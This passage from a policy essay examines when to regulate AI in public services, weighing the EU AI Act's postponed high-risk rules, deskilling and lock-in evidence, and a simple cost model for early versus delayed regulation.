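| Stand-alone, for private use (such as hiring) | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | Never, unless redesigned |
| Stand-alone, for public authorities (such as benefits) | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | 2 August 2030 |
| Part of a regulated product (such as a medical device) | 2 August 2028 | 2 years | Never, unless redesigned or for public authorities |

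A company that first sells a hiring system in January 2027 would have had to comply under the old cut-off. Now it won't have to, as long as it doesn't change the design. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, including copies sold later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that one lawful unit on the market before the cut-off is enough, so the company could still be selling exempt copies in 2035. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls the provision "a loophole".

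The benefits agency has less freedom, because its system must comply by August 2030 in any case. But if the agency starts refusing claims automatically in November 2027, it can do so for 33 months before the Act's duties on human oversight apply. Article 22 of the GDPR would still protect claimants during that time.

The scope of the loophole will depend on what counts as a significant change. A vendor that replaces the language model inside its hiring software has probably made one, and most vendors will want to do that every year or two. The exemption may therefore matter less for AI than for machinery. It also gives vendors a reason to put off improvements. American air-pollution law had this effect after 1970, when Congress exempted existing coal plants from the standards for new ones unless their owners modified them. Many owners kept old plants running for decades and fought in court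 over what counted as a modification.

The EU had fair reasons for the postponement. Technical standards and guidance were late, some member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the duties, and, according to the European Union text, keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably. But these reasons don't explain why a private system should stay exempt indefinitely once the standards exist. By contrast, the same text gave providers whose systems were already on the market only four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated content. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the EU's data protection bodies objected as early as 2021 to exempting existing systems.

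People who disagree about the AI Act itself still object to the delay. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators reopened key parts of the Act before those parts had started to apply. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* warns that powerful companies may learn to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but objects that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Legislators did reject a looser European Commission plan that would have tied the start date to when the standards were ready. But they have now moved a fixed date once, and companies can ask them to do it again in 2027, when more systems will be in use.

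### Harm that a later law cannot reach

Legislators could have covered existing systems instead of exempting them. The European Convention on Human Rights and the US Constitution forbid punishing someone for an act that was not a crime at the time, but a law that requires a company to change its system from next year does not punish past acts. EU courts normally allow new rules to apply to the future effects of existing arrangements. EU legislators also chose to exempt older products from the new product liability rules.

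A later law usually can't fine a company for decisions that were lawful when its system made them, but it can still help the victims. In 2024 the British Parliament quashed the convictions of hundreds of people who had run Post Office branches and been prosecuted for theft or false accounting on evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. Parliament could clear their names and compensate them, but some of the convictions were about two decades old, and some of the people had already died.

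Time limits can defeat a claim even when the law was clear from the start. In England, someone who wants a court to review a public body's decision must normally apply within three months. A claimant who learns after two years that a faulty system refused their allowance is too late unless the court extends the limit.

Suppose an agency's AI system wrongly refuses 2,000 people a year, and each victim has six years from the refusal to claim compensation. If a journalist exposes the flaw after ten years, the 8,000 people refused in the first four years, out of 20,000 in total, will be too late to claim. They could still claim if the six years began when victims could first have discovered the flaw.

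The AI Act's newest time limit applies to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The office has five years to act, counted from the day an infringement happens or, if it continues, from the day it stops. If a company withdraws an unlawful system in 2029, the office's time to act would normally run out in 2034, even if nobody had discovered the infringement by then. Such limits exist because companies can't keep evidence and witnesses ready forever, but they work badly for harm that shows up only in statistics, which nobody may examine for years.

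### Evidence that nobody collected

A regulator who starts work after an agency has automated its decisions may find no record of what the system did and nothing to compare it with. If the agency did not measure its caseworkers' error rate before automating, and the system now decides every claim, nobody can tell whether the system makes fewer errors than the caseworkers did.

AI tools can come into use faster than they are evaluated, as has happened in British courts and advice services. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, mapped 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system, mostly in administrative, civil and family matters. Of the 27 live tools, 22 had no public evaluation. Only seven of the 45 had one. Governments had run three of those seven evaluations on their own tools, and a vendor had commissioned another.

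Twenty-nine of the tools are for staff and professionals, who use them for jobs such as transcription, research and scheduling. The others mostly give the public information or help them fill in forms. The figures therefore do not describe judges handing cases to machines. Organisations may also have tested their tools without publishing the results. But even a summary can sway a decision, and Sargeant found no study of how using AI in a UK justice setting affected the people whose cases were involved.

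The review also covers human oversight, which official guidance treats as the main safeguard. Developers described human review of the output for 17 tools and no such review for ten. For the other 18, it was unclear whether people reviewed the output. No evaluation of a British deployment had examined whether the human reviewers did this well.

Caddy, an assistant that drafts answers for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, shows how a good opportunity to test a tool can be wasted. Its developers randomly sent some of the advisers' requests to Caddy and others to a human supervisor, which is a sound way to test it. But they had published only selected results, in a blog post that omitted the sample size and how the people seeking advice had fared. Six local offices already had the tool, and a national expansion was due in 2026. Once every adviser relies on Caddy, it will be harder to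 compare it fairly with human supervisors.

Records also have to include the personal details, such as age, that are needed to check how well a tool works for different groups. Sargeant describes an Australian study of a tool that sorts requests for free legal help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tool's accuracy score was 0.67 overall but 0.54 for older people, and it was low for them even in the areas of law where the tool otherwise did best. The researchers could see this only because they knew which requests came from older people. No British study in the review had made the same check.

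Researchers can collect evidence before a tool spreads. For example, a randomised trial of Housing Helper, a British chatbot that gives housing advice, is under way, with results expected in spring 2027. In the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute calls for a national centre to find out which uses of AI work in public services.

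### Skills that fade and staff who leave

To take decisions back from AI, an agency needs people who can still make them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI can weaken an expert's skill. Four Polish clinics introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

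The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients examined without it. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study was not randomised, and other things changed besides the use of AI. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from those examined with it. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was also lower than before the AI arrived. If AI helps and the patients were alike, that figure should have risen, so lost skill is probably not the whole explanation. Three months is also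 a short time to lose a skill. Perhaps the doctors had got used to waiting for a prompt and might soon drop the habit. Sargeant notes that judges and lawyers in the British justice system worry about losing skills to AI, but nobody has tested whether they do.

An agency can lose expertise when caseworkers leave and are not replaced, even if those who stay remain as skilled as before. Suppose it had 200 caseworkers, who each decided 500 claims a year, and it stops hiring when the AI system takes over. If 15 per cent of the remaining caseworkers leave each year, 104 are left after four years and 89 after five. Those 89 could decide fewer than half of the agency's 100,000 claims a year. The agency could recruit more caseworkers, but someone would have to train them.

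### Organisations that cannot do without the system

Even an agency with enough caseworkers may find it hard to return to human decisions, because it has already spent the savings from the AI system on something else. A housing office may also have connected its software to the system and stopped collecting medical evidence itself. The vendor knows this and can use it to negotiate better terms when the contract comes up for renewal.

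The Post Office shows how long such dependence can last. In December 2019 the High Court found that its accounting software, Horizon, had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls in branch accounts. By then the harm to people was widely known, and the government owned the company. Yet the Post Office was still running its branches on Horizon in 2025, because its attempts to replace the system had gone badly. Horizon is conventional software with a clear specification. A system that has learned its own way of weighing medical notes may be harder to replace with an equivalent, although a language model that works from written instructions could be easier to replace than Horizon.

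Dependence also weakens outside regulators. A regulator may have the legal power to halt the benefits system, but it will hesitate to do so if 100,000 people would have to wait for their money. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the regulator keeps formal authority but loses real authority. California could bar Waymo from freeways within days partly because passengers had other ways to get home.

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) concludes from this kind of lock-in that the timing of regulation matters as much as its content. This is too strong as a general claim, and the paper is conceptual, with no data to support it. Regulating a parking app late can have very different results from regulating a benefits system equally late.

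### What waiting costs

A simple model shows when delay matters. Suppose a government rule made now would cost society 10, including compliance and any useful work it prevents. The AI system has a 30 per cent chance of proving harmful. If it does and there is no early rule, people lose 20 before a later rule could take effect. They lose another 80 after that unless the government makes the later rule, which costs *C*, including replacing the system and retraining staff.

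If the system turns out to be harmful, the government will make the later rule only when *C* is less than the 80 it would save. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

0.3 × (20 + the smaller of *C* and 80)

If an early rule always works, acting now costs 10. Waiting costs less only if *C*, the cost of the later rule, is below about 13. If *C* is 40, waiting costs 0.3 × 60 = 18. If *C* is 90, the later rule is no longer worth making, so the government accepts the harm and waiting costs 0.3 × 100 = 30.

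But early rules are often wrong. Suppose the early rule has a 50 per cent chance of missing the harm, which leaves the government where it would have been had it waited. Acting now then costs 10 plus half the cost of waiting:

| Cost of a later rule | Waiting | Acting now, if the rule always works | Acting now, if the rule fails half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 13.75 |
| 40 | 18 | 10 | 19 |
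| 60 | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| 90 | 30 | 10 | 25 |

With the unreliable rule, waiting is better until the later rule costs about 47, compared with 13 for the reliable one. The case for acting early therefore depends on how quickly the later rule becomes expensive, how good the early rule would be, and how likely harm is. If the chance of harm were 10 per cent instead of 30, waiting would never cost more than 10, so an early rule costing 10 or more would save nothing.

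The government has to guess all these numbers, and interested parties will guess differently. A vendor can tell buyers that its system is easy to replace and later tell a regulator that replacing it is impossible. The model also counts no harm from a bad early rule beyond its cost of 10, so it may make early rules look better than they are.

### The case for waiting, and for going slowly

Laws become entrenched too. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that detailed early rules can lock first assumptions into law and limit what people learn by experiment. It also cites the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often ends up serving the firms it regulates, because those firms care about it more than the public does. An early rule that requires heavy paperwork might benefit the largest AI companies.

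Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, gives examples of regulating too late and too early. Two decades of inaction left governments struggling with the harms of social media, while American restrictions in 2001 set the country back in stem-cell research. The US computer crime law of 1984 shows that a badly drafted early rule can also be hard to correct. Read literally, it made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail, and the Supreme Court did not narrow it decisively until 2021.

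The AI Act is some evidence for waiting to regulate. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules on general-purpose models while they negotiated. But it was easier to foresee which decisions would matter to people than which technology would make them. The original proposal already listed hiring and access to public benefits as high-risk uses, and those choices still look sensible.

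A government can also slow adoption, as a middle course between making a full rule and waiting. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman analyse this option in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes the economy grow faster but might turn out to be very harmful, and people learn over time whether it is. Some industries that adopt it may be unable to return to the old technology. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first, then faster as disaster comes to seem less likely.

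They also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power. A more productive technology offers larger benefits, but it would also do more harm if it went wrong. Firms adopt too quickly when other people bear part of that harm. One rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough, because the risks vary. A government might therefore restrict the most dangerous uses and leave the others alone.

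The timing model gives a rough estimate of the value of slow adoption. If a government lets only a quarter of agencies adopt a system while it gathers evidence, the early loss might fall from 20 to 5 and the cost of a later rule from 40 to 10. The expected cost is then 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, compared with 18 if every agency adopts the system while the government waits. Slow adoption is better than full adoption if the other agencies lose less than 13.5 in benefits by holding back. They might lose much more if the system is as good as Waymo's cars are on city streets.

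Acemoglu and Lensman's theoretical model can't establish how slow adoption needs to be. Their result also assumes that people learn about the risk as time passes. If they learn mainly by using the technology, slower adoption delays that learning. A flaw that affects one claim in 10,000 would appear about ten times a year among 100,000 claims, but only two or three times among 25,000, and the agency might dismiss those as chance.

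### Keeping a way back

When nobody yet knows the right rule, a government can still try to reduce the cost of a later one. Suppose that good records and spare staff cut that cost from 90 to 40. The expected cost of waiting then falls from 30 to 18, so these precautions are worth taking if they cost less than 12. If they cost less than 7, waiting with these precautions in place is also better than the early rule that fails half the time. A government can take such precautions without knowing what will go wrong, which gives them an advantage over rules against particular harms.

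One possibility is an expiry date. A legislature could let the agency automate refusals for three years, after which the permission would lapse unless renewed. The agency would then have to justify continuing, instead of its critics having to justify stopping. However, expiry dates often fail to work as intended. The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire after about four years, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. If the agency has dismissed its caseworkers by the third year, the legislature has no real choice but to renew, so an expiry date needs to be combined with some other measure that makes it possible to refuse renewal.

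Mandatory logs are much cheaper. Even if the agency stored five megabytes for every claim, 100,000 claims a year would take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Each record should hold what an investigator would need to trace an error. The main drawback is the risk to privacy. The agency would be keeping medical notes for years, so it would need strict limits on who could read them. Logs also don't help the agency decide the next claim without the system.

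Retained staff can do that, but they cost more. If a caseworker costs 50,000 a year, keeping 20 of the original 200 costs 1 million a year. They could decide 10,000 randomly chosen claims a year without AI, which would keep them in practice and provide a permanent comparison with the system. But at the earlier error rates of 5 per cent for staff and 2 per cent for the system, they would make 300 more wrong decisions a year than the system would. It would be kinder to claimants to have staff decide those claims in parallel with the system, without seeing its answers, and to send every disagreement to a senior official. For a similar reason, American aviation regulators encourage airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions.

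Twenty caseworkers could not take over 100,000 claims at once, but they could teach others. If each experienced caseworker can train two recruits a year, 20 become 60 after one year and 180 after two. Starting with five, the agency would have only 45 after two years and 135 after three. While it rebuilt its staff, it would have to keep using the faulty system for some claims, let a backlog build up or pay doubtful claims provisionally. The number of experienced caseworkers to keep therefore depends on how long claimants could bear the disruption.

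An agency that can afford only one of these measures should probably start with logs, because they cost little and nobody can create them afterwards. It can hire caseworkers again later, though slowly, and a legislature can add an expiry date to a permission it has already given. The EU nevertheless postponed the AI Act's logging duties along with the other high-risk rules. Detailed standards for logs were not ready, but a simple duty to keep the input, output and model version could have started in August 2026 without them.
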